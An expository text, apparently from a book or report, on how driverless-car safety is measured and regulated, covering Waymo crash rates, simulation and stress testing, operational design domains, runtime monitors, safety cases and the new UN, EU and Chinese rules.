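About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates, across all the companies that file reports, that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap in severity between human and driverless crashes. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger in the car. This estimate concerns how bad a crash is once it has happened, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile is spurious. Airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

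The narratives are another weakness, because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to extract facts from the text. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model's output from the narrative agreed in only 7. Jang therefore relied on the recorded fields to study which party hit the other. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars ran into other vehicles about an eighth as often as other vehicles ran into them, whereas the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

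Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, although some critics suspect that robotaxis brake oddly and get hit from behind. The interval for that estimate ran from 65% less often to 3% more. Waymo's larger data set has 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, against 169 expected. This 48% reduction is the smallest for any crash type in which Waymo reports a significant difference in injuries.

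The choice of human drivers to compare with also matters, since average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than that group over 25.3 million miles. A New York team compared Waymo with professional drivers but has retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to a note on Nessen's (2026) article about the report, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The team had reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times that of the city's for-hire fleet. Even with sound data,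 this result would have been weak, because it was based on three Waymo crashes, and the 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that many flaws in the data bias the comparison against Waymo, since people report crashes with a Waymo more reliably than minor crashes with each other. This is probably right about minor crashes. The bias matters less for serious injuries, which the police usually hear about anyway.

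### Which rates are established

On the surface streets of these cities, Waymo's cars have clearly had far fewer injury and airbag crashes per mile than average human drivers. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, although it rests on three crashes and on Waymo's own benchmark. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo's figures are convincing but lack independent confirmation. Teoh and colleagues had only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes to work with, and their interval for cyclists ran from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

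Waymo's death rate is not established. In an older post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that a fleet giving 50,000 rides a week might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. He also criticised Waymo for implying that it was already saving lives. The fleet is now far larger, but Waymo still considers its mileage too small to calculate a separate fatality rate.

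A rough calculation supports that caution. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo cars had been in two, the upper bound would be 6.3, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is above the human rate, so the difference would not be significant. Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026, after the published data end, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Comparisons that ignore fault would count crashes like these for both Waymo and human drivers.

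There is also no established rate for freeways or snow. Neither the Waymo nor the IIHS comparison has a category for collisions with animals, and police records would be a poor benchmark because few people report hitting a cat.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a driverless crash rate for other American companies. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, eight times the rate it gives for the average American. Most of those miles had a human safety monitor in the car. The comparison probably overstates the difference, since companies report more of their crashes than ordinary drivers do. But Tesla's early figures give no reason to assume that Waymo's record applies to driverless cars in general.

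### Simulating a one-in-a-million event

Simulation lets developers test a car without putting anyone at risk, and it can run much faster than real time. The simplest method is to draw the behaviour of pedestrians, other cars and the weather at random from a model of the street, run the simulation *N* times and count the collisions. If the true probability of a collision is *p*, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(*pN*). Reducing this error to 10% requires about 100 collisions. If *p* is one in a million, that means about 100 million runs, or 384 million for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true value.

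Importance sampling reduces the work by making dangerous events common and then correcting for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of a scenario *x* in the model of the street, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Each collision counts with the weight *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

*p* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ hit(*x*ᵢ) × *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here hit(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose a collision happens only if a pedestrian steps out late and the detector misses her. Each event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the two are independent, so *p* is one in a million. In the altered simulation each event happens half the time, so about a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Every collision has the weight (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. With 300 runs and 75 collisions, the estimate is (75/300) × 4 in a million, which is one in a million. Its standard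 error is 10%, and the unaltered simulation would need about 100 million runs to match that.

Choosing a good *q* is much harder in real traffic, because a collision may depend on hundreds of small decisions by several road users. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous moves at the right moments. Most of a journey contains nothing critical, so training on whole journeys provides very little useful information. The researchers deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the rest. The simulated traffic mostly behaves normally, but at a critical moment a car may cut in with a raised probability, which the program records so that the weights can correct for it afterwards. The researchers tested a real car on tracks in Michigan by feeding it simulated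 traffic. The evaluation ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, which would reduce 100 million runs to between 1,000 and 100,000.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for examples of failure instead of estimating the probability of failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that prevents mid-air collisions. A simulator normally makes random choices at each step, such as how a pedestrian accelerates or how much noise affects a sensor. In a stress test, a learning program makes those choices instead. It is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for each unlikely choice, so it searches for the most probable sequence that ends in a crash. For example, a crash caused by three events in a row that each have a 1-in-10 chance scores higher than one caused by a single dash into the road with a 1-in-10,000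 chance. The worst-case proofs use the same game without the penalty for unlikely behaviour.

Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a car approaching a crosswalk. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, found collisions that were more likely to happen than those found by an older search method, and it needed fewer simulator runs. But the search often settles on crashes that no car could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of the car. To address this, Anthony Corso and colleagues changed the reward in 2019 to favour crashes in which the car had behaved improperly. They also rewarded the program for finding new kinds of failure, because it tended to keep returning the same one.

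Later work has combined the two aims. Harrison Delecki and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to produce a varied sample of failures instead of only the most likely ones. TeraSim, an open-source platform that Haowei Sun and colleagues released in 2025, both searches for unknown failures and estimates crash rates. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can generate a tornado or an elephant in the road, along with the data the car's sensors would record.

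Testers can also deduce where failures are likely. Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis and colleagues did this in 2024 with four open autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They broke traffic down into simple situations, such as merging, changing lanes and crossing a junction, and calculated the point at which a car should stop waiting and go. For example, if a car needs five seconds to clear a junction and another vehicle is approaching at 50 km/h, that point is when the other vehicle is about 70 metres away. They tested the autopilots close to these points, always from starting positions in which a safe choice existed.

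All four autopilots had serious faults, including collisions, software crashes and broken traffic rules. Random simulation would rarely reveal many of them. If a fault appears only when three quantities each fall within a particular hundredth of their range, it will show up in one random run in a million. The researchers also argue that an autopilot that passes the most critical cases will pass the easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. That seems reasonable for software that follows explicit rules, but not for a neural network, which may handle a gap of 70 metres correctly and fail at one of 90.

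### Where the probabilities come from

All these estimates depend on *f*, the model of how people, animals and weather behave. In the pedestrian example, suppose people really step out late 3 times in 1,000. The 300 runs and their 75 collisions would be the same, but the correct weight and the resulting estimate would be three times as large.

The assumption of independence can matter more. Suppose heavy rain falls on 10% of journeys, and both late steps and missed detections happen only in rain, each with a probability of 1 in 100. Each still happens once in 1,000 journeys on average, but the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because they would only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. Stress testing is less sensitive to such errors, because a crash it finds is a real fault in the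 software even if the model gives it the wrong probability. But it too can use only the events that somebody has put into the simulator.

A probabilistic model checker avoids sampling altogether. It takes a model in which every transition has a probability and solves equations for the exact answer. Suppose somebody is standing on the kerb as a car approaches. In each second the person steps out with probability *s*, the car gets past with probability 0.19, and otherwise nothing changes. If the person steps out, the car fails to stop in time once in 1,000 cases. The probability *x* of a collision satisfies:

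*x* = 0.001*s* + (1 − *s* − 0.19)*x*, so *x* = 0.001*s*/(*s* + 0.19)

| Chance per second of stepping out (*s*) | Collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 5.0 |
| 2% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 20.8 |

The solution is exact in every row, but only observation of real pedestrians can show which row applies. The same was true of the robot that often failed to save the second simulated human, because its calculated failure rate depended on how likely the humans were to move towards the hole. An engineer who is unsure of *s* can give the checker a range. For *s* between 0.5% and 2%, the answer is between 2.6 and 9.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters.

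### Events that nobody has seen

A range helps when engineers know that something happens but not how often. However, in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman argued that most of the remaining danger may come from kinds of event they have never thought of. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for 100 million miles, then permanently fix every kind of surprise that appeared. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

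| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind appears once per | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a test of 100 million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Kinds found and fixed | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises that remain | almost none | 99.9% |

In the right-hand column, the engineers make a hundred successful repairs and the car is hardly any safer. This illustrates what Koopman calls a heavy tail, in which each kind of event is extremely rare but together they are common enough to matter.

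In one such event, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the car then drove 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped where they were. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, so a simulator would have penalised it only if someone had thought to include a scenario with a person under the car.

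Waymo's record is evidence that rare events have not overwhelmed its cars so far. The crash figures cover every surprise the cars met in 271 million miles, whether or not engineers had foreseen it, and the injury rates are still far below those of human drivers. The concern about rare events is stronger for deaths, where there is little data, and for new places, where the cars may face deer or black ice instead of the hazards engineers have already dealt with.

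A fleet's operator can also estimate how heavy the fleet's tail is. A formula by I. J. Good, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of surprises. In the left-hand column of the table, each kind has appeared about ten times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the right-hand column, nearly all of the hundred surprises are unique, so the estimate is close to 100%. The result depends on how engineers sort events into kinds, since a dog and a coyote in the road could count as one kind or two. Outsiders would need descriptions of all the surprises to make this calculation, but the federal reports cover only crashes.

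## Weather, operating limits and safety cases

Engineers cannot show, by proof or testing, that a driverless car will cope with every kind of weather. An operator can still keep the car out of conditions in which there is little evidence that it is safe, for example by leaving it in the garage when the roads may be icy. Such restrictions are part of the car's operational design domain (ODD).

### Writing weather into the assumptions

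On the parked-car street, assumption K3 was that full braking takes at least 7 metres per second off the car's speed every second. Rain can make this false. On a wet surface that allows only 5, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 26 metres to stop, so it would hit a person 21 metres ahead at about 26 km/h. The designer cannot command the rain but can forbid the car to drive in it. The guarantee then needs two statements:

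- While conditions are within the ODD, K and S together imply that the car hits nobody.
- The car moves only while conditions are within the ODD.

The proof about collisions now excludes bad weather, so somebody has to make sure that the car stays out of it. The next table gives an illustrative ODD for the street.

| Condition | Limit | What the car can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
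| Place | this street | its position on a map | very little |
| Time | sunrise to sunset | the time on a clock | darkness under a storm cloud |
| Rain | up to 2 mm an hour | drops on the windscreen | water left by an earlier shower |
| Grip | braking of at least 7 m/s² | the braking it has just used | how much more the road allows |
| Visibility | people detectable at 21 m | objects it has detected | objects it has not detected |
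| Standing water | up to 5 cm deep | the extent of the water | the depth |

The lower rows are hard to check from inside the car. Braking gently at 2 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least 2 m/s². To find out whether it allows 7 m/s², the car would have to brake fully, which is dangerous in traffic, and the result might be different ten metres further on. Fog is even harder to check, because the detector returns the same empty list whether the road is empty or the fog is hiding someone.

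Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD). The car must recognise the ODD's limits, anticipate leaving them, and respond when a condition no longer holds. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day and road markings. The list is open-ended but does not include grip or standing water.

A narrow ODD makes the proof easier but the car less useful. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into smaller sets of conditions, which reduces this loss. For instance, a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² still stops within 21 metres from 43 km/h, so it could keep driving in the rain at that speed if it could reliably detect a wet road.

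### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek, that recovering it took days, and that there had been another flood incident in the city about two weeks earlier.

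The car had detected the water, so the fault was in its response. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but the car has to stop if the water is deep enough to carry it away. A car that cannot tell the difference needs a rule for how much doubt justifies a stop. If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds about 0.1%. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and it would be smaller on a fast road, where another driver may run into a stopped car. This may be why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although the filing does not give a cause.

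The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed, as an interim remedy, the conditions in which they may drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. In May it was still developing the final remedy. Waymo took the same approach in the later recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA notes that the company restricted freeway driving until it had a software fix.

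Restrictions like these can make a broken assumption true again within hours, but they depend on predicting where the water will be. On 18 November, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco while Waymo's cars were on the streets. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manholes and a Waymo car that stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's robotaxis caused traffic jams and that Waymo suspended its service.

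Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from 23 November, before the next storm, because heavy rain and unusually high tides were forecast, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Pausing service based on a forecast means the cars don't have to detect floodwater themselves, but it also takes them off streets that stay dry.

### Monitoring an assumption during the journey

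Forecasts are too coarse to predict a patch of fog, so a car also needs runtime monitors, which are software that checks during operation whether a rule or an environment assumption still holds. The care robot's enforcer did this for ethical rules. On the parked-car street, an engineer might want to monitor K2, the assumption that the detector reports anything in the path within 21 metres.

The monitor cannot count the people whom the detector misses. It can, however, use objects whose positions are already on the map, such as lamp posts:

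1. As the car approaches a post with nothing in front of it, the monitor records the distance at which the detector first reports the post.
2. It takes the shortest of the last three distances as the detector's current range.
3. It limits the car's speed so that the car can stop within that range.
4. If the range falls below 10 metres, it starts a fallback, a manoeuvre that ends the journey safely.

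With the delay and braking assumed in K2, K3 and S, the limits are as follows.

| Detector's current range | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 21 m or more | 50 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h |
| 10 m | 31 km/h |
| under 10 m | fallback |

Engineers can prove that the software follows these steps, for example that □(range < 10 → ◇≤0.5 fallback). The proof now depends on a different assumption, that the detector's range for people is at least as long as its range for lamp posts. Fog shortens both ranges, so the monitor should detect it. The monitor would miss the detector's difficulty in detecting children, which was the fault in the simulator tests.

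The measurements also arrive late. If the posts are 30 metres apart, a car travelling at 50 km/h can drive through fog for two seconds before it reaches the next post. Monitors therefore work best for conditions that change slowly, such as thickening fog or worn brakes. They help little with K1, the assumption that nobody steps out closer than 21 metres, because the car may not be able to stop in time once somebody steps out.

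False alarms are another problem. Suppose one journey in 1,000 is foggy, and the monitor raises an alarm on 99% of foggy journeys and 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 journeys it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten out of eleven stops will be unnecessary. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fog.

### What the fallback must guarantee

When a monitor raises an alarm, an assumption behind the car's ordinary plan may have just failed, so the fallback has to be safe without that assumption. For example, a car that is stopping because its detector has failed cannot rely on the detector to find a parking space. It could instead follow an escape plan that it checked while the detector still worked, like the fail-safe trajectories in the BMW tests.

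The EU regulation requires a "minimal risk manoeuvre" when a car reaches the edge of its ODD. The car should stop in the safest possible place, signal its intention to other road users, and aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may drive on only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Stopping this gently from 31 km/h takes about 14 metres, but the monitor starts the fallback at a range of 10 metres. To stop gently within that range, the car would already have to be going 25 km/h or slower.

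Where the car stops matters as much as the braking. A car that stops beside a rising creek may still end up in the water. On Oak Street, the stopped car was safer than it would have been in the flood, but it blocked other people's way out. China's new standard ranks the places where a car should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car that hands control back to a driver should aim to stop at the roadside, without obstructing traffic, if the driver does not take over. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

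The EU regulation also lets a remote operator ask a stopped car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. This could have cleared the lane on Oak Street if the car could find a safe way around the water. But a storm may stop many cars at once, when the remote staff are busiest. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of the new UN rules. The new phrase seems more accurate, since stopping reduces some risks and can increase others.

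### A safety case for the street

A safety case can combine all these proofs, tests and monitors in one argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 led to 167 deaths. For the driverless car, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on this street in daylight and dry weather. A short version of the argument could have these steps.

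| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The software commands full braking within 0.2 seconds of a report | model checking | proved, for the modelled software |
| If K and S hold, the car hits nobody | the stopping-distance calculation | proved |
| The detector meets K2 | simulations and track tests with figures of adults and children | estimated |
| The brakes meet K3 | 300 full stops on a dry track without a failure | estimated |
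| People and animals rarely violate K1 | recordings of the street | estimated |
| The monitor reacts to fog in time | a proof about its code and trials in artificial fog | partly proved, partly estimated |
| The car can stop at the kerb without creating a new danger | a survey of the street | judged |
| The list of hazards is complete enough | reviews by engineers and residents | judged |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | the regulator's decision | judged |

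Some of the estimates can be combined into a rate. Suppose that somebody enters the car's path at a distance that K1 allows on one passage in 1,000. The collisions per million passages might then be:

- 1 because somebody steps out too close, violating K1
- 1 because the detector misses somebody, if it does so once in 1,000 cases
- up to 10 because of weak brakes, since by the rule of three, 300 successful stops show only that fewer than 1 in 100 fail

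Most of the total of 12 comes from a lack of evidence about the brakes, which may be excellent. Another 2,700 successful stops would reduce the brakes' share to 1 and the total to 3. Writing the argument down is useful because it exposes gaps like this. However, the multiplication assumes that the failures are independent of people's movements, and the steps that rest on reviewers' judgment have no numbers. More brake testing would not reveal, for example, that the reviewers had forgotten about cyclists.

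### Objections to safety cases

The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a safety case. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

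Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that a reviewer can be given that job, which is reasonable if the reviewer is independent and has enough time and expertise. Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases either, but proposed shorter documents called "risk cases" that would focus on the main dangers.

It is also unclear how much confidence a long argument deserves. If ten steps are all necessary and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right could be from 50% to 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found cases where each gave implausible results. A safety case doesn't need an overall number if it states each doubt clearly, but the regulator still has to decide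 whether the doubts together are small enough.

Critics also point out that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. Industries that adopt safety cases usually change other practices at the same time, so a later fall in accidents is weak evidence that they work. The main argument for safety cases is that fixed tests are worse for new technology, because a regulator would have to know all the dangers before writing the tests.

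Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer both defines the acceptance criteria and supplies the evidence. The regulation also provides for audits, spot checks and tests by the authorities, which can limit the resulting bias. But a manufacturer that understands its car far better than the regulator does will still have an advantage.

### The new international rules

Despite these objections, governments have made the safety case central to their first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. A United Nations forum in Geneva approved the rules in June 2026 as two separate texts. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ.

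| | UN Regulation | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | a template that each country may adopt |

The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. There are 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would block it. That seems unlikely, since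 the countries that voted in June were unanimous, and the regulation should enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The Global Technical Regulation needs no such period, but it does not bind carmakers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start that process or give written reasons for not adopting the rules. In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems.

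Both texts require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system. The manufacturer must also test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, submit a safety case, and monitor the cars after they go on sale. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the texts rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

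### A competent and careful driver

The safety case has to show that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, describes this driver as a general comparator, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could use data on suitable human drivers, a model of how such a driver behaves, or both, with no preferred approach.

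The choice can determine whether a car passes. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead on the parked-car street. Suppose also, for the next table, that every car brakes at 7 m/s² and human drivers take one second to react.

| Driver | Speed before the child appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, half-second delay | 50 km/h | hits the child at 32 km/h |
| Attentive human | 50 km/h | hits the child at 48 km/h |
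| Human who slowed down for the parked cars | 30 km/h | stops nearly 2 m short |

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo compared its car with an attentive human driver. The car is much safer than that driver, but much less safe than one who had already slowed down. "Careful" surely covers how people drive before an emergency as well as during one, so a model that tests only reactions leaves out part of the standard.

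### Numbers in the European rules

The EU's own regulation has applied since 2022 and sets more numerical limits. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car need only slow by 20 km/h before impact. On a literal reading, a car that brakes from 50 km/h to 30 km/h before hitting a child meets this requirement, while a car that had already slowed to 25 km/h beside parked cars and hits the child at 10 km/h fails it. Manufacturers may depart from these figures if they can show that the car is free of unreasonable risk, which should allow the more careful design.

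Under another requirement, the car must avoid a collision with somebody who moves into its lane, "independently of environmental conditions", if the collision is at least 1.41 seconds away at 50 km/h. The threshold varies with speed and assumes braking at 6 m/s². On ice, a car needs more time than the threshold allows, whatever its speed, so it could not comply by braking alone. A manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads from the ODD or find another way to avoid the collision.

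A footnote in the regulation also gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when a system comes onto the market. Manufacturers may use other measures, so the rate is not a legal limit. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left the footnote unchanged.

At an average of 25 mph, the criterion equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for American drivers in the RAND calculation. By the rule of three, demonstrating it on the road would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles. Waymo's driverless fleet had covered just over a third of that distance by June 2026.

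The safety case for the parked-car street would fail this criterion. If the street is 200 metres long, a car driving continuously on such streets at 50 km/h makes 250 passages an hour. With three collisions per million passages and one death per 100 collisions, the rate is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, or 75 times the EU figure. The input figures are invented, but they show how a risk that seems tiny for one passage can be too high for a car that makes hundreds of passages an hour.

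### Standard tests and evidence from the road

China has added fixed requirements to the international approach. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, was published on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to Qianlong's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), the industry ministry said before publication that the standard covers the core of the Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed requirements and uniform test scenarios. Uniform tests let a regulator compare cars from different companies directly. They also give companies a reason to tune their cars to the tests, so the tests work better as a supplement to a safety case than as a replacement.

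Neither kind of evidence can show before approval that people will behave as the manufacturer assumed. In-service monitoring is meant to check this afterwards. Manufacturers collect data from cars on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities. The data can reveal a false assumption before anyone gets hurt. For example, the safety case for the street assumed that somebody steps out too close once in a million passages, which predicts three such events in three million. If that assumption is true, the probability of nine or more is only about 0.4%. If the fleet records nine, the operator should therefore lower the cars' speed on that street or remove the street from the ODD, even if every car swerved in time.
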